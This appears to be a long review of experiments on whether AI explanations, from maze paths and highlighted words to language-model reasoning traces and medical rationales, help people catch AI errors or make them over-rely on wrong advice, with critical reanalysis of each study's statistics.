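When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong (relative AI reliance of 48% and relative self-reliance of 66%). So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. People with no experience of AI could hardly do so when the explanation was a paragraph of text, switching 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Those with experience switched 51.1% and 36.9% of the time. This comparison came from an exploratory analysis of small groups, and experience was self-reported, so it is only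 weak evidence that method expertise helps.

### Recognising a mistake

Getting people to look at an explanation is useful only if they can recognize a mistake in it. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose a task in which almost anyone can recognize one. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the AI's exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

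In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. As their theory predicts, the path helped only where it saved a lot of work. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving the answer alone, even in the largest mazes. Participants would have had to translate each word into a step on the maze, which took away most of the saving.

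Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the mistake as obvious as they could by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate could easily be above zero, but people clearly don't have to accept wrong advice just because it comes with an explanation. However, the blue line is closer to an error alarm than an explanation, because a system could only draw it if it had already detected that its answer was wrong.

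The ordinary highlighted path was also unusually informative. It was legal whenever the AI's answer was right and illegal whenever it was wrong, so a careful reader could always tell right answers from wrong ones, which real explanations rarely allow. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues had started two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the AI highlighted its answer in the text. They stopped both early because they saw no sign of a large effect. They think even the longer passages were too easy to skim, which is plausible, but it means the results supported their theory only in the second kind of task they tried.

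*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations helped people with easy decisions but not with hard ones, which seems at first to contradict the maze results. The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. About half saw which words had most influenced the AI's prediction. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. Zhang and colleagues measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. About 92% chose the same profession for the easiest biography, and about 47% did for the hardest.

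On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted fewer of the AI's errors than people who saw only its answer. The benefit shrank as the decisions got harder and disappeared for the hardest. Wrong advice misled people even on the easiest biographies, and explanations only partly prevented this. Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to make no difference to easy decisions, since people could make those without help.

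The statistical evidence is modest. Difficulty significantly changed the effect of explanations on agreement with the AI's errors (p = 0.039), but not their effect on accuracy (p = 0.118). When the researchers divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard, they found no significant difference between the two groups in how far the AI's errors had shifted their choices away from those people made unaided.

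The contradiction with the maze experiments comes mostly from two different meanings of "hard". A large maze is hard because it takes a long time to search, but the rule against crossing walls is as clear as in a small one. A biography is hard when it fits two professions, and rereading it may not settle which is right. In the large mazes and the easy biographies, people could recognise a mistake once something drew their attention to it. In the hard biographies, they had nothing to compare the AI's answer with, so highlighted words could only show why the AI chose it.

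This accounts for much of the other evidence too. The arguments for wrong answers to the logic questions had no equivalent of a crossed wall, and people who read them accepted more errors. With book reviews, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was wrong by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see those errors and learned to be wary. This is uncertain, because they also write that the AI's errors overlapped with people's own more on book reviews than in the other tasks. The beer reviews are a clearer exception, because highlights led people to accept more errors even though the AI made some that most people would have avoided alone.

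People therefore almost always need to be able to recognise a mistake for explanations to help them, but this ability doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. Participants in the meal experiment knew what rice looks like, but they also had to notice that it was missing from the list.

### Biased predictions

Some people hope that explanations will help users correct unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas at Austin led an experiment on this. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*, an AI predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override it. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, and others saw ones that highlighted words related to gender.

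Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words concerned gender. These overrides were no more accurate than the others, and neither explanation made participants more accurate than people who saw no explanation. ScienceBlog gives no sample size, so the precision of the 4.5-point estimate is hard to judge.

Participants rightly reacted to the gender words, but like a highlighted ruler in a skin photograph, a highlighted "she" is little evidence that a particular prediction is wrong. To know which predictions to override, participants would have to judge the profession from the rest of the biography, which is the original task.

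Participants who saw job-related words had the opposite reaction, which may be more worrying. They often assumed that the AI was free of gender bias, and were less likely to override it. But a model can still be biased if it uses innocent-looking words that are more common in men's biographies. An auditor could discover this without explanations, by comparing many predictions for men and women.

### Limits of the evidence

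Nearly all the participants were online workers doing short tasks for small payments. Zhang and colleagues paid a bonus of one penny for each correct answer, so participants lost almost nothing by accepting an error. In another maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze solved, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when the stakes were higher. Professionals have far more reason to check than crowd workers, but they also have less time and may have different habits.

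The AI in these experiments was also wrong often, in 16% to 35% of cases. Researchers need errors to measure overreliance. But someone who handles 30 cases with an AI that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 74% chance of seeing no errors, and may stop looking for them. If so, these experiments underestimate overreliance on more accurate systems.

Most sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which left participants little time to learn the AI's weaknesses, and few got the feedback they would need to do so. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only during training, and Zhang and colleagues gave none. Bansal and colleagues gave it after every item, which led some participants to rely on the AI less and others to rely on it more. One participant followed the AI's advice on book reviews for a few rounds, got two answers wrong, and then started reading every review carefully. Another, working on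 beer reviews, got several wrong on their own and switched to accepting the AI's answer every time.

A study with many participants can also test only a few model errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested 3,800 people, but their finding about missed errors depends on three odd apartments, all with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Bansal and colleagues used eight wrong predictions in each set of reviews. Adding participants makes the result for those errors more precise, but it does little to show whether people would catch other kinds of errors.

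Minor details of presentation matter too. In pilot studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that adding a progress bar, giving the AI a name or stating its accuracy changed the results. The differences between these experiments may therefore be partly due to their interfaces as well as their explanations.

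## Experiments with people reading language-model reasoning

A language model's explanation is usually ordinary prose, so people can follow it and object to a particular step without knowing what a feature weight is. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested whether people do object when the AI is wrong. Most of their participants were students or online workers, and in most of the experiments at least 40% of the answers or arguments were wrong.

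### Problems that participants could not solve

Palod and colleagues had high-school graduates judge DeepSeek R1's answers to engineering entrance questions because they wanted readers who could follow an argument but couldn't check the answer by solving the problem themselves. Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answer. The other four groups of 25 each also saw one type of explanation, which was the model's reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided rationale or a two-sided rationale.

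The paper reports accuracy and the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, the error detection rate is twice the accuracy, minus that share. For traces, this gives 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8%.

| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% |
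| Answer and one-sided rationale | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| Answer and full trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
| Answer and two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

Traces and two-sided rationales each raised accuracy by 6.6 points. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but caught about as many errors. (Both groups caught 46% of errors, according to the paper's separate figures for accepted errors.) People who saw two-sided rationales accepted more right answers and caught more errors than people who saw only the answer, but they accepted fewer right answers than people who saw traces.

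Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided rationales "persuasive but not informative", but their own figures support a more favorable view of traces. People shown traces accepted more right answers, while their acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed. If traces had merely made people more agreeable, they should have accepted more wrong answers too.

The paper reports no significance tests, and the groups were small. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, chance would often produce a gap as large as the 6 points between two-sided rationales and the answer alone. The rise in accepted right answers with traces, from 61% to 76%, is harder to explain by chance. But each participant contributed several judgments and half of the problems were the same for everyone, so even this result is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent judgments.

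According to the published ratings, participants found the reasoning trace helpful for about 62% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, finding a trace helpful should therefore raise belief in the answer only from 50% to about 55%. But participants accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, and caught only about 16% of the errors among them. They caught about 78% of the errors when they did not find the trace helpful. Participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

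The same calculation gives a different result for two-sided rationales, where participants who found them helpful still caught about 55% of the errors, possibly because readers can compare two arguments, somewhat as in a debate between two models. For the exam integral, which the AI got right, the argument in favour contains the actual calculation, while the argument against lists mistakes that somebody might make, such as misapplying the symmetry rule. A reader who can't integrate may still notice that nobody has pointed to a mistake in this particular solution. When the answer is wrong, the model writing the objections can point to a real mistake if it can find it.

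### Flaws that readers notice

Some flaws in an argument are much easier to see than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 crowd workers a picture with a short moral scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable, and a passage of reasoning written by GPT-4V. The researchers had checked that the reasoning was sound, then planted flaws in some passages by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction, or adding a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

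Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the passages with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, 39.4% of those with a missing step, and 15.5% of those with no flaw. Compared with a flawless passage, they were more than four times as likely to report an error in a passage with a contradiction, but only about two and a half times as likely in one with a missing step.

Almost anyone can compare two sentences or look at the picture again, just as almost anyone can see that a path crosses a wall. A missing step, like a biography that fits two professions, is harder to check, because the reader has to know what a complete argument would contain. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues had an AI judge examine reasoning from six models without any planted errors. Some of these omissions were probably harmless, since writers routinely skip steps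 that readers can fill in, and some participants may have regarded the planted omissions as harmless too.

The passages also varied in wording. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of passages with hedged wording ("might", "seems"), 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording ("clearly", "without doubt"). The paper describes this as a loss of error detection, but the percentages appear to include flawless passages, because the average for flawed passages alone would be about 58%. So confident wording made people less likely to report errors in general, including false reports about flawless passages. The paper reports that the effect was largest for missing steps, which people already seldom detected.

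People trusted the system less when they noticed a flaw in its reasoning. On a seven-point scale, those who reported the planted error rated their trust at 1.99. Those who missed it trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as those who read flawless reasoning (3.23).

The researchers asked everyone directly about errors, and each person read only one passage. Someone reading the reasoning behind the twentieth answer of the day, without being asked about errors, would probably notice fewer of them.

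### Layout and format

Finding a flaw in a long text takes effort even when the flaw is easy to recognise. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better layout would help. The 125 participants were undergraduates, and the problems were grade-school arithmetic, such as finding the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Participants could presumably have solved most of the problems themselves.

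One group read the AI's solution as ordinary text. Three other groups each saw the same solution in a different interactive layout: text that appeared one step at a time, simplified computer code, or a diagram linking each quantity to the ones it came from. All three layouts showed the question and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Layout | Correct judgments | Wrong step identified | Seconds per problem |
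|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column of results is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each person saw were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, better than any group did. A layout could therefore have raised this score just by making people more suspicious. Finding the wrong step is better evidence, since the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually miss. People using the interactive layouts were significantly better at finding the wrong step and slightly, though not significantly, faster. The experiment can't show which feature was responsible. Having the original numbers in view may have mattered as much as the diagram.

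In these layouts the reasoning itself stays the same. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) instead varied how a model organised its reasoning. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty participants looked for errors and said which format they preferred.

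| Format | Preferred overall | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Step-by-step text chosen by vote among several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

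The most popular format was one of the worst for locating errors. But step-by-step text and ordered subproblems tied for second in popularity, and people located more than 90% of the errors in both. A format's popularity was therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, though the less useful formats were not consistently more popular.

Lim and colleagues also emphasise that false alarms were most common with two of the popular formats, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Each person judged one solution per format and only about half of the solutions were sound, so false-alarm rates of 7.7% to 20.8% represent roughly two to five people. The difference in locating errors is more convincing, with about one miss for step-by-step text and nine for a plan. But the comparison isn't quite like for like, because the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two formats, ordered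 subproblems and templates.

Readers of plain step-by-step text located 95.5% of the errors in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, but only 66.1% in the earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues. This may be partly because Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises, whereas the earlier experiment had nine kinds of error, including missing steps.

### How well people think they did

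Both layout experiments gave people flawed reasoning and told them to find the flaw. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary task. With help from a chatbot, 559 American adults solved ten logic problems in the style of the law-school entrance test. The researchers chose five problems that the AI got right and five that it got wrong. Participants had to consult the chatbot at least once per problem but could answer as they liked, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

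| | Answer only | Summary of the trace | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw summaries trusted the AI more than people who saw only answers, but solved no more problems. Both groups used GPT-5, so a difference between models can't explain this result. People who saw full traces solved fewer problems than either group and overestimated themselves the most. This result is harder to interpret because GPT-5's full traces are hidden, so this group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. They also had to read the trace before pressing a button to see the answer. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but the smaller model may have written less clearly, so the group's lower score could be due to the model's prose rather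 than the length of its traces.

The paper doesn't report how people did on the problems that the AI got wrong. If the models gave the same answers as when the researchers chose the problems, the AI got five right and five wrong. People who saw only answers solved 6.18 problems on average, so they must have solved at least 1.18 of the five that the AI got wrong. For people who saw full traces, the minimum is 0.46. Both true figures could be much higher, so the experiment shows that people who saw full traces solved fewer problems, but not that they caught fewer errors.

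Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, but these ratings did little to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer had the higher rating only 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Seeing a trace or a summary did not significantly change this. People who said they carefully planned and monitored their thinking while working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

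Fernandes and colleagues suspect that fluent text makes people feel they have understood the problem. They point out that people who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated themselves more, even after allowing for differences in trust. But this is a correlation between two things people reported after the task, and people who believe they did well may remember the experience more fondly.

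People's descriptions suggest they used the same text in very different ways. In the full-trace group, about 35% said they mostly took the AI's answer, while 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's reasoning. About 10% found the traces burdensome, and one participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". Among people shown summaries, 28% mostly took the answer and 29% made the comparison. Making the comparison may have helped people even if the average across everyone doesn't show it, but the paper doesn't report scores by type of use.

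### Knowledge that the AI lacks

Sometimes an AI's reasoning is sound but its answer is wrong because it lacks information that the reader has. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, created this situation with 752 online participants who acted as hiring managers. In each round, they decided whether to hire a candidate, saw an AI's recommendation, and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, but nobody told them which ones were correct.

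For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same information, a score for education and a score for experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had more weight than either other score in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score. Some participants saw no reasoning with the AI's recommendation, some saw a single line of reasoning, and some saw three lines that all led to the same conclusion.

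| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy between the two phases, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People relied on the AI less once they had information it lacked, as they should. But those who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance by less, even though they knew the reasoning left out the most important score. They had also made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, which is more evidence that deciding first offers limited protection against over-reliance.

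The effect was small, since four points of agreement is less than one decision in 20. Chen and colleagues conclude, mainly from the smaller rise in accuracy, that reasoning crowds out what only the person knows. But that rise is measured from the first phase to the second, and they also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase. The rise may therefore be smaller partly because accuracy started higher. The higher agreement in the second phase is more direct evidence of misplaced reliance, but it combines agreement with right and wrong recommendations.

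The length of the reasoning made little difference, with nearly the same agreement for one line of argument as for three. This fits the clean comparison in the chatbot experiment, where even a short summary raised trust. Shortening a trace may save people time, but these experiments give no reason to expect that it will stop them from relying on the trace too much.

### An experiment in which explanations helped

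Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit on the same kind of law-school logic problem. Eighty science and engineering students answered ten problems each, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six of them. There were four groups of 20: one saw only the AI's answer, one also saw the probability the model gave each option, one saw an explanation adapted from a test-preparation guide, and one saw an explanation by the model. The researchers measured how often people chose the correct answer when the AI's was wrong, which they call recovery. Recovery is a stricter test than error detection because a person can reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one.

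| Shown with the problem | Agreement with right advice | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the model's explanations, people followed far more of the right advice and recovered from more of the wrong advice. Explanations that merely persuaded people could not have done both. This group was the only one to beat the AI's own score of 60%, but the experiment can't establish synergy because no group worked without AI. The group that these explanations helped most also gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust.

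The result for accuracy is strong, with a gain of 24 points and significant differences from all the other groups. The result for recovery is less certain because it depends on only four wrong answers and 20 people per group, with 38 recoveries out of 80 compared with 22. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake. Even with the model's explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the errors.

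The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which a person works out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. A hundred students took part, again in groups of 20. The group that saw explanations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 16.2% of the wrong advice, the lowest rate of any group with AI help. The group that saw probabilities had the highest rate, 37.5%, though the differences among the groups were not quite significant. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered a puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either prose or a heat map. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation barely changed their accuracy, which was then 48.8%, but made them more confident.

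### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that logic problems are easier to check, since everything a reader needs is on the page and the explanation, like the problem, is in words. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to match each phrase to a shape, much as participants in the maze experiment had to translate "left, up, right" into steps. This may well account for the difference between Cohen and colleagues' two tasks. It can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used law-school logic problems, and their explanations led people to accept more errors. Summaries didn't help on such problems in the chatbot experiment either.

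The students' ability could also explain the difference, but their scores give no sign that they were unusually good at these problems. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, although they could have scored 60% by accepting every answer. In the chatbot experiment, the group that saw only answers got 61.8% right with an AI that scored 50%. The comparison is rough because the problems were different, but it suggests that the students had more to gain, since they were rejecting over a third of the AI's right answers. They also had a better reason to read carefully, because they earned money for every correct answer, whereas participants in the chatbot experiment earned a bonus for correctly estimating their own scores.

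In the exam experiment, when participants said they couldn't solve a problem, their accuracy was 46.7% with the AI's answer alone and between 51% and 59% with any kind of explanation. When they said they knew the answer, their accuracy was 80.0% with the AI's answer alone, but 63.6% with a trace and 61.5% with a two-sided rationale. These subgroups are small, and people who claimed to know the answer had to give it before they saw the AI's. Still, this is the opposite of what we would expect if explanations helped only people who could already do the task. These figures measure overall accuracy, though, and people who can't solve a problem may gain mainly by accepting more right answers. Finding a particular mistake seems to take more knowledge, and the best results for that come from students checking problems that were mostly well within their ability.

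The type of error matters when researchers plant it. A planted error is usually in one place, surrounded by sound reasoning, whereas a model that misinterprets a logic problem may produce a consistent argument in which no single step looks wrong. But this difference doesn't explain why one result was good and the others were bad, because the wrong answers in both the student experiment and the chatbot experiment were the models' own. The errors in the chatbot experiment may have been more convincing, because its researchers kept problems on which GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b performed equally, including some that both got wrong. A mistake that two models make may also seem plausible to people.

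The explanations also differed in what they covered, which may matter more. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option and how it related to the argument, and they showed its output unedited. Students who doubted the AI's choice could therefore apparently read its comments on the other options, including the correct one. The explanations for the visual puzzles argued only for the AI's choice. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had prepared one for every option, but Cohen and colleagues don't say whether the third group of students read all of them or only the one for the AI's choice. The expert explanations raised recovery by about 9 points, compared with 20 for ChatGPT-5's comments. The two kinds of explanation also differed in author and wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covering every option.

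The exam experiment comes closer to isolating it, because the same model wrote both the one-sided and the two-sided rationales. With two-sided rationales, participants caught 53% of the errors instead of 42%, but accepted 68% of the right answers instead of 75%. The students, by contrast, improved on both measures, perhaps because comments on every option include a case for the right one, while an argument against an answer shows only that it could be wrong. A multiple-choice test always lists the right answer, but for an open question the model would first have to think of it as an alternative to its own.

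## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

If explanations only help people catch mistakes they are able to recognise, doctors should benefit from them more than the public does, at least within their own field. Researchers have tested this with dermatologists, radiologists, psychiatrists and primary care physicians, and in one case with factory inspectors. The results conflict, partly because several experiments report average accuracy but not how well people caught the model's errors.

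### Lay people judging moles

The mole experiment by Xu and colleagues was half of a larger study that also tested physicians. Both halves compared four kinds of support. One showed only the AI's diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it. The other three added a heat map, similar images and a rationale by GPT-4V, respectively.

The 623 lay participants each judged 12 photographs. About half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which makes it possible to measure how much the AI changed their accuracy.

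| Shown to lay people | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| The same with a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same with a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

With every kind of support, people lost more accuracy on the AI's errors than they gained on its right answers. Their average accuracy still rose because the classifier was right on 10 of every 12 photographs. Written rationales raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, for an average gain of 7.7 points. If people reacted the same way to a classifier that was right less than about 58% of the time, they would do worse with written rationales than with the bare diagnosis.

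The evidence that rationales made people more deferential is moderately strong. The gain and the loss were both larger with rationales than with the bare diagnosis, though neither difference is statistically significant alone (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11). But the gap between the two changes was 11.3 points wider with rationales, which is significant (p = 0.03).

The average also combines very different results for benign moles and melanomas. With AI help, accuracy rose by 11 points on benign moles but by only half a point on melanomas, which could be chance. The AI therefore helped people avoid some false alarms but hardly helped them find cancer.

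Poor rationales were persuasive too. Three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and how well it supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation scored badly, people gained about 9 points more from a rationale than from similar images, and at least 11 points more than from a heat map. Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, rationales also made people's confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy.

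These detailed figures come from a preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the published version, the lead author gives the same figures for rationales, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.

### Physicians naming skin diseases

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They looked at a photograph and entered up to three possible diagnoses, with an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases to help with spelling. Most photographs showed atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash), Lyme disease, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer that can resemble a rash). The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI would be correct on about 79% of them.

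Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. AI help raised this by 21.5 points on average. The order of the four kinds of support was the reverse of the order among lay people:

| Shown to physicians | Average change in accuracy of first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +25.8 points |
| The same with a heat map | +21.6 |
| The same with similar images | +21.0 |
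| The same with a written rationale | +17.7 |

When the AI was wrong, no kind of support changed the physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall" against bad advice.

That may be true, but physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Lay people began at about 70%, and with rationales they lost 21.1 points when the AI was wrong, or roughly 30% of their right answers. If physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points. About 76 physicians answered before seeing the AI's advice, and each saw two or three wrong diagnoses. At their average accuracy, they would have had around 20 right answers in these cases and lost about six, an effect small enough to miss easily.

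Accuracy is also a poor measure of deference on this task, because a physician can switch from one wrong diagnosis to another, such as from eczema to the AI's suggestion of pityriasis rosea when the patient has Lyme disease. Nearly nine in ten unaided diagnoses were wrong, so physicians could have followed many of the AI's errors without becoming less accurate. In the lay experiment, by contrast, each mole was either a melanoma or benign, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up a right one.

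The physicians often passed over correct advice. With AI help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in about 79%. So when the AI gave the right diagnosis, they put it first at most 42% of the time, and they left it out of their three diagnoses at least a quarter of the time. Some of their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may have been a general reluctance to take its advice.

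The finding that physicians gained least from rationales is also uncertain. The 8-point difference between rationales and the bare diagnosis isn't significant, and there were only about 38 physicians for each kind of support. Physicians and lay people also read different rationales. For lay people, the researchers told GPT-4V to follow the tutorial's melanoma checklist, and for physicians, they told it to write for a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology.

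Rationales may also have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with rationales. When the AI was wrong, the correlation was still higher with rationales than with other kinds of support. Primary care physicians can refer patients to a dermatologist, so knowing when they are likely to be wrong could be more useful to them than a few points of accuracy.

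### Medical students on the same task

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. They report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether the AI was right or wrong. This comparison is fairer than the one with lay people, and it supports the view that expertise helps protect people from following an AI's errors.

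The main statistical test, however, uses a measure that does not distinguish deference from lack of skill. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were never right in a case where the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, after adjustment for other differences (p = 0.037).

Someone can meet this definition while ignoring the AI. Suppose a physician has an 11.5% chance of being right in each of two cases where the AI is wrong. She would get both wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and would then count as deferential even if she had never looked at the advice. A student with a 7.8% chance of being right in each case would count as deferential 85% of the time. A difference of less than four percentage points in accuracy could therefore produce the whole gap between the two groups.

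In the same analysis, people who said they knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential, about the same as the difference between physicians and students. Deference did not fall steadily with clinical experience in the preprint, although Columbia DBMI describes physicians' resilience as increasing directly with it. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but those with 5 to 10 years, or more than 20, differed little from the one-to-three-year group.

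Each extra point on a three-question test of careful thinking also went with a drop of 4.4 percentage points in the share of deferential people. In one question, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and takes 40 days to cover a loaf, and people have to work out when it covered half. The quick answer is 20 days, but the right answer is 39. If the measure of deference partly reflects skill, though, careful thinkers may just have been better at diagnosis.

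### Seeing the AI's advice before or after deciding

The other half of the participants in both experiments saw the AI's advice along with the photograph. They answered, then answered again with the advice hidden. Xu and colleagues found that this order made more people defer to the AI, and they call the result clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

The data support this only weakly. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher when the advice came first, but the difference was not significant for any kind of support. Among physicians with written rationales, the share was 19 points higher, but each of the eight combinations of order and support had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to three or four people. After adjustment for other factors, it was 12 points and not significant (p = 0.15).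 For physicians who saw only the diagnosis and confidence, the order made practically no difference.

Final accuracy was nearly the same in both orders. The adjusted differences were half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and neither was significant. The forcing designs in the meal experiment also left average accuracy almost unchanged, but they clearly helped people when the AI was wrong. The skin study gives only weak evidence of such a benefit.

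Having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer may still be a sensible precaution. It leaves a record of what the doctor thought without the AI, and a disagreement could prompt a second opinion. But it takes longer, and doctors who expect to see the AI's answer soon may put less effort into their own.

### Wrong advice to specialists

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases from an X-ray and a short patient history. They saw diagnostic advice from the start, and it was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from an AI.

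| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right in both cases with wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Advantage of right over wrong advice, in points | 40.1 | 37.5 |

The first two rows imply that when the advice was wrong, radiologists were right in about 50% of cases and the other physicians in about 38%. But radiologists' accuracy was lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the difference was at least as large as for the other physicians. Their training seems to have made them better at reading X-rays in general, but no less sensitive to advice.

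The study had no group without advice, so the 40-point gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. A physician who was wrong in both cases may have been unable to diagnose them alone. But Gaube and colleagues found that the largest gaps were in cases with well-known traps, such as disease hidden behind the heart or at the top of a lung. A radiologist who follows the standard guidance to check those places could find the error, but one who starts from the suggested diagnosis may not check them.

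The radiologists recognised bad advice to some extent, rating it an average of one point lower than good advice, compared with 0.4 points lower among the other physicians. They also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often, even when it was wrong.

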